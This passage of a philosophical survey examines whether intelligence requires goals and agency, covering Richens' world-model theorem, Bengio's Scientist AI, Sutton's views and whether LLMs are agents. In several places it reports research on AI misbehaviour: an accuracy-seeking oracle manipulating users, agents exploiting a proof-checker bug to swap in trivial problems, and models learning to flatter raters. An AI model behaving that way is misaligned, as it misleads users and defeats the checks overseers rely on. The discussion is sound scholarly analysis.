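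The agent also has to be competent. For every goal of up to n steps, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1, for example, it must do at least 90% as well as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues show that an observer who knows only how this agent would act, given each goal, can estimate how its world works. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then:

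|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. At 1,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.024. The more steps an agent can handle, the more accurate the model in its policy must be.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. For example, suppose a robot faces a sticky door. The robot's goal is either to turn left and then have the door open at most k times in the next 100 attempts, or to turn right and then have it open more than k times. Its first turn shows which bet it has taken. If the door opens on 70% of attempts, a perfect agent turns right when k is 50 and left when k is 90, and switches at about 70. An observer can repeat the test with different values of k and estimate the probability from the value at which the robot switches, even though the robot never reports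 a number and may have no component that stores one.

No real agent would meet the theorem's standard on every goal, although the proof uses only n of them. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a version of their method on agents that failed completely at some goals, which they trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. Agents that randomise therefore still need knowledge of the world, although the estimates recovered from them are less accurate. Cifuentes also proves the result for less versatile agents, which need to manage only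 goals that combine two alternatives.

In the theorem, a "world model" is only a set of approximate probabilities for where each action leads. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning surprisingly ambiguous, since researchers use it for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator. Richens and colleagues stress that the agent's policy encodes these probabilities, which doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. The model may also leave out rare events.

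The requirement doesn't apply to simple agents. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent whose goals all concern the next state. Even if it chooses perfectly, its choices put no limits on what the probabilities could be, because it can pick the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. The theorem isn't about bacteria, but it suggests why a rule like the one bacteria follow can be enough for something that never has to plan a route.

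So agency without intelligence seems possible only for agents with simple goals. An agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals must know a good deal, and most people would count that knowledge as at least part of intelligence. Chollet might not, because the theorem constrains what a versatile agent's policy contains but not how the knowledge got there. Engineers could in principle build all of it in, and he would count that only as skill.

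### Why knowledge doesn't make an agent

The theorem doesn't show that anything with a good enough model of the world must be an agent. Richens and colleagues' comparison of their result with earlier work helps explain why. Planning produces a policy from a model of the world and a goal. Researchers can also infer an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world, and the new theorem derives the model from the policy and the goal. Each inference needs two of the three items, so a model without a goal doesn't determine a policy, just as a road map doesn't determine where to drive. Even a system with both a good model and a goal may fail to reach the goal because it plans badly.

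Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor described earlier, has an excellent model of its data but no goals. So intelligence can exist without goals, at least in concept, unless its definition requires them.

More familiar examples are harder to find. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) mentions a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. This example separates intelligence from the power to act but not from goals, since such a person still has wishes. People with the syndrome often keep a little power to act, too. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, for example, dictated a memoir by blinking one eye.

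Conversely, an oracle could answer questions, perhaps better than any person, but would pursue no aims of its own. Chen's group use the example of the Oracle of Delphi to argue that LLMs can be intelligent in this way.

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) makes the idea less strange by comparing intelligence with physical strength. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. If we measure strength by what someone can do with it, a person and a machine can have it together, although only the person decides where the load goes. Barak thinks that GPT models, the LLMs behind ChatGPT, could similarly provide intelligence to whoever uses them.

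Part of Barak's argument is that developers use most of the computation for these models to teach them to continue text, and comparatively little to adapt them afterwards. This seems weak, because a small amount of training can still determine how a model behaves, and developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since 2023. Barak does accept that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or even a prompt can turn a GPT model into an agent. If many such agents get most of their intelligence from the same model, he expects them to compete with each other rather than one dominating.

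In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Eric Drexler describes AI as a pool of resources, not an entity. Some models prove theorems and others design proteins, and engineers can copy them, combine them or have one delegate work to another. Drexler sees no sign that these systems will merge into a single being, and he attributes the expectation that they will to our habit of picturing machines as people. In a person, learning and acting always go together, but developers can train and test a model before deploying it.

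Drexler makes a good case that a great deal of intelligence needn't belong to one big agent, but this doesn't mean that there are no agents. A city's labour force is also a pool of resources, and it consists entirely of people with plans of their own. Whether AI contains agents depends on which systems are in the pool and how people connect them.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues worry that highly capable AI agents could escape human control. Their 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to be intelligent without being an agent. They break agency into intelligence, "affordances" (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI system needs all three to pose this danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and very few affordances. Their definition requires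 an agent to have some intelligence, so *E. coli* would barely qualify, but that depends on how they choose to use the word "agent".

They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A picture-labeling program that has learned only to give accurate probabilities for each label has no such preference. But if its designers give one label twice the weight of another, it has a preference, even though it still only labels pictures.

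Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, a world model, would generate theories of cause and effect and weigh them by how well they explain the data. The second would take a question and a possible answer and use those theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. Each properly posed question has only one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system would have nothing to choose. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next.

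Such a system could still help with experiments by estimating how much each one would reduce its uncertainty. People would then carry out the most informative ones. Like the passive predictor in the earlier toy example, the system would never pull a lever itself, but a person could use its estimates to choose which one to try.

However, a predictor's answers can change the events it predicts. Suppose that depositors read a system's forecasts about a shaky bank. If it publishes a 5% chance of failure, they stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate once published, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. If the predictor makes that choice, it is also choosing how likely the bank is to fail.

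Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to keep this kind of choice out of the predictor. They call a predictor "disinterested" if its training doesn't favour any particular effects of its answers. Such a predictor can still predict that the 90% forecast would start a run on the bank, but its training favoured neither starting bank runs nor preventing them.

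To achieve this, they require "consequence-invariant" training, which fits the predictor to a fixed set of records and some starting assumptions, and never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. Developers also may not use those results to choose between versions of the predictor. If somebody later records what happened to the bank, the record can go into the data for a future training run, but only as one more fact to explain.

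Another difficulty is that people with goals wrote nearly all of the training text, so a system that learns to imitate them may pick up their goals too. The design therefore separates what people have written from what is true. If a web page contains a threat, the system learns that a certain author made that threat, and tries to explain it rather than imitate it.

A harness, which the paper calls a scaffold, would supply any agency the overall system needs. The scaffold could search databases, run tools and decide which answers to release. In the bank example, the predictor would estimate what would follow from each forecast, and the scaffold would choose between the forecasts using written rules that people can inspect. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold would also use the predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause certain harms, and withhold it if the risk is too high.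 The predictor would have no goal of its own, just as tide tables have none when a captain uses them to reach a destination.

A similar division can exist inside an ordinary chatbot's prompt. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that giving a character an objective in a prompt doesn't give that objective to the model generating the character's actions. An actor can read a swindler's lines without planning a swindle. It is usually easy to tell the actor's own goals from the character's, but this is harder with an LLM, which produces both in the same stream of text. Bengio's design would instead put the goals in code that people can read.

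The 2026 paper supports the design with a theorem:

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data, and each is weighted by how common it would be before training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply such a share. For example, if dangerous predictors made up at most one in a billion of any group, and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm, but this is an assumption that would need testing on a real system.

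Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that the predictor has no goals. It defines a dangerous predictor by the harm it would cause, so a predictor with harmless goals, or goals it never achieves, could still count as safe. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but doesn't give a finished method for doing this. It gives a detailed argument that a general predictor without goals could be designed, but doesn't yet demonstrate one.

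### When answers count as actions

Genewein and colleagues agree that intelligence and agency can exist separately in theory, but they add that an oracle is already an agent if it answers people in a world that persists from one question to the next. Its actions are the text it produces. It has less control than a robot, but people read its answers and act on them. (Genewein and colleagues credit Bengio's Scientist AI proposal to Lu and colleagues' 2024 paper, which actually describes The AI Scientist, a different project to automate research.)

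An oracle is an agent by the textbook definition, and the 2025 Scientist AI paper concedes that it "may be viewed as an agent". Text can be enough to act with, as Jean-Dominique Bauby showed when he dictated a bestselling memoir by blinking one eyelid. But a thermostat is also an agent by this definition, so meeting it doesn't show that an oracle has goals.

A stronger argument, from Genewein and colleagues, is that an oracle that aims only to make as few future prediction errors as possible has an incentive to make the future more predictable. Even a goal as innocent as accuracy could therefore lead it to manipulate people, for example by steering its users towards questions whose answers are easier to predict.

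Suppose two oracles forecast demand for electricity, and the second also words its reports so that customers settle into regular habits, which makes demand easier to forecast. The two may do equally well on last year's records, which their reports can't change, but the second would make fewer errors on next year's demand. Training on live results would therefore favour manipulation, while training on fixed records would give it no advantage. This is why Bengio and colleagues forbid live feedback, and the rule seems a good answer to Genewein and colleagues' argument as far as training is concerned.

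But the rule doesn't apply to customers. Suppose several companies train their oracles only on fixed records, and each year buyers renew their contracts with the company whose oracle made the fewest errors. If one oracle happens to make its customers more predictable, its company will tend to keep more contracts, even though nobody intended this and no training run rewarded it. By choosing this way, the buyers would be doing what the 2026 paper's rule forbids developers to do.

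### Turning tools into agents

Buyers may also want an agent, and an oracle is easy to turn into one. The 2025 Scientist AI paper describes a user who asks the system what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, has a program carry out the answer, feeds the result back in and asks again. The user might do this deliberately or without realising that they have built an agent. Richens and colleagues help to explain why the conversion takes so little work. They point out that an accurate model of the world can yield good plans for any well-defined goal without further experience, so a user with such a model may need only a sentence to state the goal.

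Companies have good reasons to add this loop. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to remove people from the process, and they think the most influential AI systems will probably be fully autonomous. Bengio and colleagues also warn that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic AI. Drexler, by contrast, thinks powerful AI agents are possible but add surprisingly little value, because other ways to organise AI are just as capable and easier to manage.

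So far, the market has mostly developed contrary to Drexler's view, and coding agents are a major product. Van Duijn and colleagues describe them as an LLM plus a harness, which is more or less Bengio's recipe for turning an oracle into an agent. But the ease of this conversion suggests, if anything, that intelligence and agency are separable, since people can add the harness to a model that previously only answered questions and later remove it.

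The loop can also change how a system uses its intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A predictor that learned from fixed records and only estimates whether a conjecture is true would have had nothing to gain from the trick.

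Narrow systems already keep intelligence and agency apart in practice. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades, but biologists still run the experiments. If skill in one field counts as intelligence, AlphaFold has some intelligence but pursues no goals. Intelligence and agency are harder to separate in general systems, because a model that can answer questions about anything can also answer "What should I do next?" Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if that person sometimes refuses. When a user approves every suggestion unread, the model's answers determine what gets done, and the user only adds a delay.

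## Must a system have goals to be intelligent?

Whether a predictor without goals can be intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, uses a definition that requires goals. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs mimic people and don't figure out what to do, and that they have no goals. Patel objected that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is "not a goal" because "it doesn't change the world."

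Sutton takes his definition from John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" limit intelligence to working out what to do, and exclude the strength, money or luck that success may also need. A general who plans a brilliant campaign is no less intelligent if his army is too small to carry it out.

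### Sutton's argument step by step

Sutton was talking, not writing a proof, but his reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.
2. So a system without goals is not intelligent, however complicated its behaviour.
3. A goal must concern something that the system can change in the world.
4. An LLM only predicts tokens, and its predictions don't influence which tokens come.
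5. So an LLM has no goals.
6. So an LLM is not intelligent.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. A locksmith is able to open your front door even if she doesn't want to, and a satnav works out the route to Leeds although only the driver wants to go there. If intelligence is one part of an ability, the goal could come from somewhere else. Sutton's further claim that a thing without goals is "just a behaving system" isn't part of McCarthy's definition.

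McCarthy himself drew different conclusions. He wrote that intelligence comes in varying kinds and degrees, and that "Is this machine intelligent or not?" has no yes-or-no answer. He also thought that a machine should certainly count as intelligent if it passed the Turing test by persuading a knowledgeable judge that it was human. Sutton (2023), by contrast, states that intelligence is not the ability to mimic people. So although they share a definition, McCarthy would call a perfect mimic intelligent and Sutton would not.

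Step 3 is more plausible than it may look. A historian's goal of finding out who wrote an anonymous pamphlet doesn't seem to be about changing anything, but she can act on it by going to the archives. Sutton allows for goals like this, since he thinks an agent's reward should include something for a growing understanding of its environment. He seems to require that the system's own actions can help achieve the goal.

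Step 4 is true of pretraining. The next word of a web page stays the same whatever the network guesses, and only the weights change. It isn't true of an LLM in use, because the software adds each chosen token to the text and the model continues from there. An answer that opens with "Yes" will go on differently from one that opens with "No", and the user will reply differently too. When Patel made a similar point, Sutton replied that LLMs are never surprised, since they don't change when something unexpected happens. He is right that a deployed model's weights don't change, but an unexpected reply does change what the model writes next in that conversation.

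Sutton's older writings make step 5 harder to defend. If intelligence depends on goals, we need a way to tell whether a system has one, and Sutton took his from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, Sutton held in 2016 that whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer can best understand it. Someone living in a house can best understand the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, but a technician repairing it is better off thinking about its wiring. The blogger mkschleg, in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, finds the same view in a paper Sutton published in 2020, which defines a goal-achieving system as one we understand better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

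By that standard, most chatbots have goals. Someone who asks for help with Spanish homework will predict the answer far better by assuming the system will produce correct Spanish than by studying a trillion weights. The case is less clear for a network that has only been pretrained, since "it continues text" may describe its behaviour as well as any goal would. But few people use one, and Sutton's conclusion was about LLMs in general.

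### Models that learn from reward

Patel brought up mathematics, where LLMs had already reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped invent, and an automatic checker rewards correct proofs. Sutton conceded that in mathematics the models "can have a goal to find the proof" and are in some way given this goal.

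This is a large concession, because if a theorem-proving model has a goal, step 5 is false for that model, and it has some intelligence by Sutton's own definition. He didn't draw this conclusion in the interview, but said that mathematics is different because it resembles standard planning, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions. This difference may well limit what these models can achieve, but it is no reason to deny that they have goals.

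Sutton could also reply that skill in one subject isn't enough. In his 2023 list, he describes intelligence as the "domain-independent" part of the ability to achieve goals, so skill that worked only in mathematics wouldn't count. This would be a good reply if the models could only do mathematics, but the same model often writes proofs, repairs software and plans holidays.

The concession is also hard to reconcile with step 3. A proof about prime numbers does not change them, and if writing it down counts as changing the world, so does writing a translation or a diagnosis. Sutton's better reason for treating mathematics separately is that a proof can be right or wrong, whereas he complains that in the ordinary LLM set-up "there's no right thing to say". But a computer program can also be tested, and preference tuning gives a score even to a letter of condolence. The score is crude, and a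 model can learn to flatter the people who give it, but it is still the kind of reward that Sutton says defines the right thing to do.

Coding agents meet Sutton's conditions more easily than theorem provers do. They change files on a real computer, see what happens and try again. They can't work out everything they need to know by reasoning alone. If another company's server rejects a request for an undocumented reason, an agent has to experiment to find out why. This is empirical learning in Sutton's sense, though it happens in a narrow part of the world and what the agent learns isn't stored in the model's weights.

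Reward may shape a model's behaviour without giving it a goal, just as a dog that has earned biscuits for sitting may sit out of habit. An obstacle can help to tell a habit from a goal. Suppose a coding agent always uses the same library to read dates, and somebody deletes the library. If the agent keeps calling it, the training has produced only a habit. If the agent finds another way to make the tests pass, it has the goal of passing them, at least in the thin sense that describes a pattern of behaviour, which is all that Sutton's observer-based account of goals requires.

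Sutton's remaining argument is mostly about learning. In Patel's summary, Sutton thinks LLMs can't learn on the job, so AI will need a new architecture. Sutton argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to find out what particular clients like. This is a good reason to expect systems that keep learning to do better, but continued learning is a poor test of intelligence. Sutton admires the chess program AlphaZero for patiently giving up pieces to get a better position. If engineers stopped its learning, it would still play the same way, and it would be odd to say that it had lost its goal or its intelligence.

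### Does a goal from the user count?

Sutton's definition allows a system's goals to come from outside, as when a user types in a statement for a theorem prover to prove. His 2023 list defines goals in terms of maximising "an externally received number (reward)", and he told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. For a chess player the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it is perhaps getting nuts. His argument therefore doesn't support the stronger requirement, which Will Conner found plausible, that a generally intelligent system must form new goals. A coding agent could meet Sutton's definition without forming any.

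*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) casts doubt on Sutton's formula. It cites theoretical work suggesting that reward can't fully express every meaningful goal, and notes that internal drives explain much animal learning more naturally than external rewards do. If so, Sutton's account of goals is incomplete, but a goal that comes from outside a system could still count as a goal.

We rarely think that where a person's goal came from affects how intelligently they pursue it. If we learned that a wartime codebreaker was a conscript who would rather have been at home, we wouldn't think less of her codebreaking. Her own goals, such as going home, matter a great deal to what kind of agent she was, but they don't help us judge how well she broke codes.

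Choosing goals also takes intelligence. A scientist who spends thirty years on a trivial problem may solve it cleverly but still have shown poor judgement in choosing it. A system that only takes orders can exercise this kind of judgement without adopting the goal itself. If a user asks an LLM which of ten research problems is most worth solving, for example, it can compare them and defend its choice. It may lack the motivation to take up a goal unasked, but it isn't obvious why that should count as a lack of intelligence.

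### Goals that come from staying alive

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that goals supplied by others are not enough for intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) starts from the fact that living things make themselves. A cell builds its own proteins, maintains the conditions in which they fold properly, and controls what crosses its membrane. This keeps the cell alive so that it can build more. Its first goal is to continue existing, and "nobody told it to do so". An algorithm gets its objective, its data and its whole computing environment from people. Jaeger allows that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy, but holds that they always act on somebody else's behalf.

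His argument explains well why an organism's goals are its own. He argues much less for the link between goals and intelligence, because he makes it part of a definition. One of the seven items on his minimal list for general intelligence is "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". Someone who leaves this item off the list can accept everything he says about cells and still call an LLM generally intelligent.

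Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity, use common sense or create new representations of knowledge, and that there are no double-entendres in a purely formal system. LLMs now explain puns and respond to vague requests with clarifying questions. He could answer that this is only mimicry, but then he would no longer be pointing to something the systems fail to do.

Supporters of active inference offer a better link between life and understanding. In this theory, an organism constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to keep its sensations within the range that lets it survive. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) use the theory to compare organisms with generative AI. Both learn a model that can generate the data they receive, but an organism's model also has to predict and control how its actions will change what it senses, so each action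 tests the model. The paper argues that this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and that generative AI lacks it because its models are passive.

The philosopher Andy Clark, who co-wrote the paper, explains the idea with his cat in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). He often sees the cat and his furniture together, though neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail, however, does cause wailing and scratching. Somebody who can act on the world can learn the difference by doing so. A text predictor gets only a "verbal fossil trail" of what people did and what happened next. Clark compares it to someone with a huge library of past experiments who can't run any of their own.

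Clark's comparison is fair, but such a reader could understand a great deal. A doctor who has never run a drug trial can learn from published trials that a drug lowers blood pressure, and can know that this is cause and effect, because other people did the experiments. She can't settle a question that nobody has tested. So passive learning limits what a system can find out, but that doesn't show that the system fails to understand what it has learned. Clark's point also applies less to a coding agent that runs a program to see what breaks. He wrote in 2024 that AIs that acted on the world and learned from the effects would come closer to our kind of grasp of it.

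Organisms also have something at stake. *Shared worlds, shared minds* argues that they learn what matters to them by sensing the state of their own bodies, so their models of the world include what is good or bad for them. This helps to explain why a hungry animal learns about berries and ignores pebbles. An LLM has nothing that corresponds to hunger, but its training and prompt can direct it to what is relevant instead. Intelligent acts do not always serve survival either. A hunger striker, for example, may plan her campaign skilfully while risking her life.

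*The Embodied Hijack* (2026) lists biological self-maintenance as absent from current conversational LLMs and goal-directed problem-solving as present. If that is right, the biological argument shows that LLMs lack one form of agency, but showing that they solve problems without intelligence would take a further argument. Clark thinks a survival instinct in AI is not obviously out of reach, while Jaeger puts the chance of an LLM ever achieving anything like an organism's agency close to zero.

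### The Oracle of Delphi

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) briefly defend the opposing view. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, they grant that LLMs don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task, but they say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that gives correct answers but does nothing until someone consults it.

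They also try to explain why people think intelligence requires autonomy. Humans have both, so it is easy to assume that one depends on the other. Autonomy also matters for moral responsibility, but that is a separate question. They argue similarly that intelligence doesn't require a body. People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

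Many people find the oracle example persuasive. If the oracle could tell doctors which of a thousand compounds would cure a disease, and explain why the others would fail, it would be hard to deny that it was intelligent. But the example doesn't give an independent reason to believe that goals are unnecessary. The historical oracle was a priestess, who certainly had goals, and this one lacks them only by stipulation. Sutton could say that a system able to do so much would turn out to have goals, or that without them it would be an excellent reference book rather than an intelligent system.

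Conner complained at Daily Nous that the reply was too brief, and said he would press a student for much more argument. He also noticed that part of it answers a claim he hadn't made. Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence consists in autonomy, but he had suggested only that autonomy is necessary for it. The angles of any flat triangle must add up to 180 degrees, but it is a triangle because it has three straight sides. Similarly, goals might always accompany intelligence without being part of it. Conner needs more argument for this too, since he says only that he finds the idea plausible and that some experts hold it.

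Conner and another commenter, Daniel Story, also accused the article of switching from "generally intelligent" to "intelligent". The article starts by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but when it turns to aliens and brains in vats, it appeals to our willingness to call them intelligent. Story pointed out that an alien might be intelligent but lack general intelligence by this definition, because it lacked human abilities such as motor control.

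Their examples concern bodies, but the same complaint applies to the oracle, which is supposed to show that LLMs "need not initiate goals to count as intelligent". Suppose a head teacher notices that attendance drops every Friday and decides, without being asked, to find out why. If that is a cognitive task, an oracle can't do it. Chen and colleagues can reply that their definition requires only "almost all" such tasks, and that an LLM can do most of the work once somebody asks about Fridays. This seems reasonable, but it depends on how much human thinking starts with a problem that nobody has posed, which the oracle example doesn't show.

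### Three meanings of "requires"

The two sides often talk past each other because "intelligence requires goals" can mean at least three things:

- **Definition:** goals are part of what intelligence is.
- **Origin:** intelligence arises only in things that have goals.
- **Detection:** we can find out that something is intelligent only by watching it pursue a goal.

Sutton's argument and Jaeger's list of seven characteristics both depend on the claim that intelligence requires goals by definition. The oracle is a counterexample. If people who understand the word "intelligent" would apply it to a system that wants nothing, then wanting something isn't part of its meaning. Sutton can use the word more strictly, but then he can't cite ordinary usage or McCarthy in support.

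The biological arguments are mainly about how intelligence arises. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how understanding develops in creatures that must act, but someone could accept their account without making action part of the definition of intelligence. The oracle example doesn't help with the question of origin, because it leaves out how the oracle came to know so much.

Sutton has also defended a claim about how intelligence arises. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, proposes that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows knowledge, learning, perception and other abilities. In a discussion that AIhub published, he agreed it was "not unfair" to say that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting would become generally intelligent. But even if reward is enough to produce intelligence, something else may be enough as well.

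Pretraining may produce intelligence without goals. The network adjusts its weights to fit a fixed text, and the goal of that process belongs to the developers. If the result is intelligent before any training on reward, intelligence can arise in a system that has never had a goal. However, people with goals wrote almost all of the text, and the network's intelligence may depend on theirs. Even if an LLM acquired intelligence from them without having goals, it would remain unclear whether intelligence could have developed in a world where nothing ever had a goal.

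The claim about detection is the weakest of the three. Legg and Hutter relied on something like it when they set aside a system without an objective as unobservable, but a questioner can judge the answers of a system that has no goals. Even if we could detect intelligence only by watching a system pursue a goal, a system without goals could still be intelligent, just as Neptune existed before anyone could detect it.

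### Motivation without a body, and agency without intelligence

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence as having motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience. Grounding means that symbols get their meaning from consistent connections to something outside them. For example, the word "profit" in a trading program's notes is grounded if the program can check it against money that arrives in an account. A system that only predicts symbols learns which of them tend to occur together but has no reason to rank one state of affairs above another, so Ma and Narayanan say it lacks motivation.

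They don't require the motivation to be the system's own in Jaeger's sense. They argue that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that a hard enough digital goal could require as much intelligence. They regard creating new goals autonomously as a human trait that isn't part of intelligence. They say an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

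Their main example is an LLM agent that runs on a server, browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A person tells it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The person will do things for it, such as getting past a website's check for bots, but only when the agent gives explicit instructions, so all the ideas have to come from the agent. It might sell code fixes and small programs, compare the returns and put more effort into whatever pays best.

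The paper argues more convincingly that intelligence doesn't require a body than that it requires motivation. Ma and Narayanan chose their four properties so that anything with all four would satisfy five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. If a system without a body could have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body. But properties that are sufficient together may not all be necessary, so this argument doesn't show that intelligence requires motivation. Similarly, someone with degrees in law and medicine and a pilot's licence is certainly well educated, but the licence isn't necessary for being well educated.

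They include motivation because they take achieving goals to be a core part of intelligence, and something has to set the goals and measure progress. This premise is close to Sutton's, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects his. They also argue that prediction alone can't satisfy any of the five definitions, and conclude that intelligence requires grounding. Chollet's definition is difficult for them because it also applies to learners that only label examples. They could reply that the corrections such learners receive provide a ranking of better and worse, and they do cite human ratings of LLM answers as a grounded source of value. But then an ordinary chatbot also meets their requirement, which puts them closer to Chen and colleagues than their title suggests.

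Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, reach nearly the opposite result from the oracle view. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. Their theory starts from a measure of how closely a system's observations and actions are tied to what happens next:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

Here S is what the system observes, A is its action and S′ is the outcome. H measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin has an H of 1. MI, or mutual information, is how many bits of uncertainty about the outcome disappear once we know the observation and the action. P can't exceed 0.5 in any non-quantum system. A simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, scored about 0.48, and a simulated running robot scored 0.33.

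In this theory, agency has three conditions. The observation must not fully determine the action, the action must affect the outcome, and predicting outcomes from causes must differ in difficulty from inferring causes from outcomes. Intelligence also requires a system to learn, to monitor how well its interaction is going, and to change what it can observe or do when things go badly. Hafez and colleagues say that LLMs learn, as do robots trained by reinforcement learning, but that neither monitors its interaction or makes such changes.

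The conditions for agency are very easy to meet, and having goals isn't one of them. Suppose a device tosses a fair coin every minute and flips a lamp's switch if the coin lands heads. The lamp's earlier state, the toss and the lamp's new state each have an H of 1 bit. The earlier state and the toss together determine the new state, so MI is also 1, and P is 1/3, the same as the robot's. The lamp's earlier state doesn't determine the toss, and the toss affects the lamp. Forward prediction is certain, but someone who finds the lamp on can't tell whether it was already on or the device has just flipped it. So the device is an agent. A thermostat isn't, because the temperature fully determines what it does. An LLM would also stop being an agent if its software always picked the most probable token.

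The conditions for intelligence are more demanding, partly because of how Hafez and colleagues apply them. They say that an AI system fails at self-monitoring because it doesn't compute P from its own observations and actions, but nobody has shown that people compute P either. They cite the thalamus, a brain region that receives copies of sensory signals and motor commands, as a precedent for such monitoring, but they don't claim that it uses the proposed design.

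Their experiments do suggest that P makes a good alarm. When they disturbed the running robot, for instance by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors, a monitor based on P and related measures detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for one based only on the reward. In conversations between a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, and three larger ones, the measures detected every contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark that the researchers inserted.

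But an alarm needn't be part of intelligence to be useful. The tests also used robots whose learning had stopped and a small LLM that couldn't change its own settings, so they are weak evidence about "current AI" as a whole. If self-monitoring means noticing that a method has stopped working and changing it, some coding agents already do it to a degree. For example, an agent that notices its searches are returning nothing useful can write a new search tool and use that instead.

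## Are large language models agents, and which part would be the agent?

A coding agent that writes itself a new search tool behaves like an agent, but it is hard to say which part of the system is the agent. Suppose a company runs one set of weights for a thousand customers at once. The instructions describe a patient maths tutor in one conversation, a pirate in a game in another, and an assistant that chases unpaid invoices in a third. It is unclear whether the company is running one intelligence, a thousand, or none.

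Tim Crane doubts that a system answering so many people at once has a single point of view. That seems right for the system as a whole. If a pupil tells a model acting as her tutor that her father has just died, its later replies to her will take account of it, but its replies as a pirate in another conversation won't. Each conversation could still have its own point of view, so Crane's argument doesn't rule out a separate subject in each one.

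The number of agents we count in a large language model doesn't affect how good its weights are at algebra. But if a model used to chase unpaid invoices sends somebody a threatening letter, we may want to know which agent sent it and whether the same agent is also teaching children.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. They point out that even someone who regards an LLM's beliefs and desires as a useful fiction has to decide which outputs to explain by the same set of beliefs.

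### Weights, hardware and conversations

The weights are an obvious candidate because they hold most of the general ability and last until somebody deletes them, but they do nothing on their own. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers to identifying the model with whatever we talk to. First, a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to seems to. Third, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits. The third objection matters most for agency. The same weights will produce arguments for a landlord in one conversation and for his tenant in another, so any goal the weights had would have to be very general, such as giving whatever reply suits the context.

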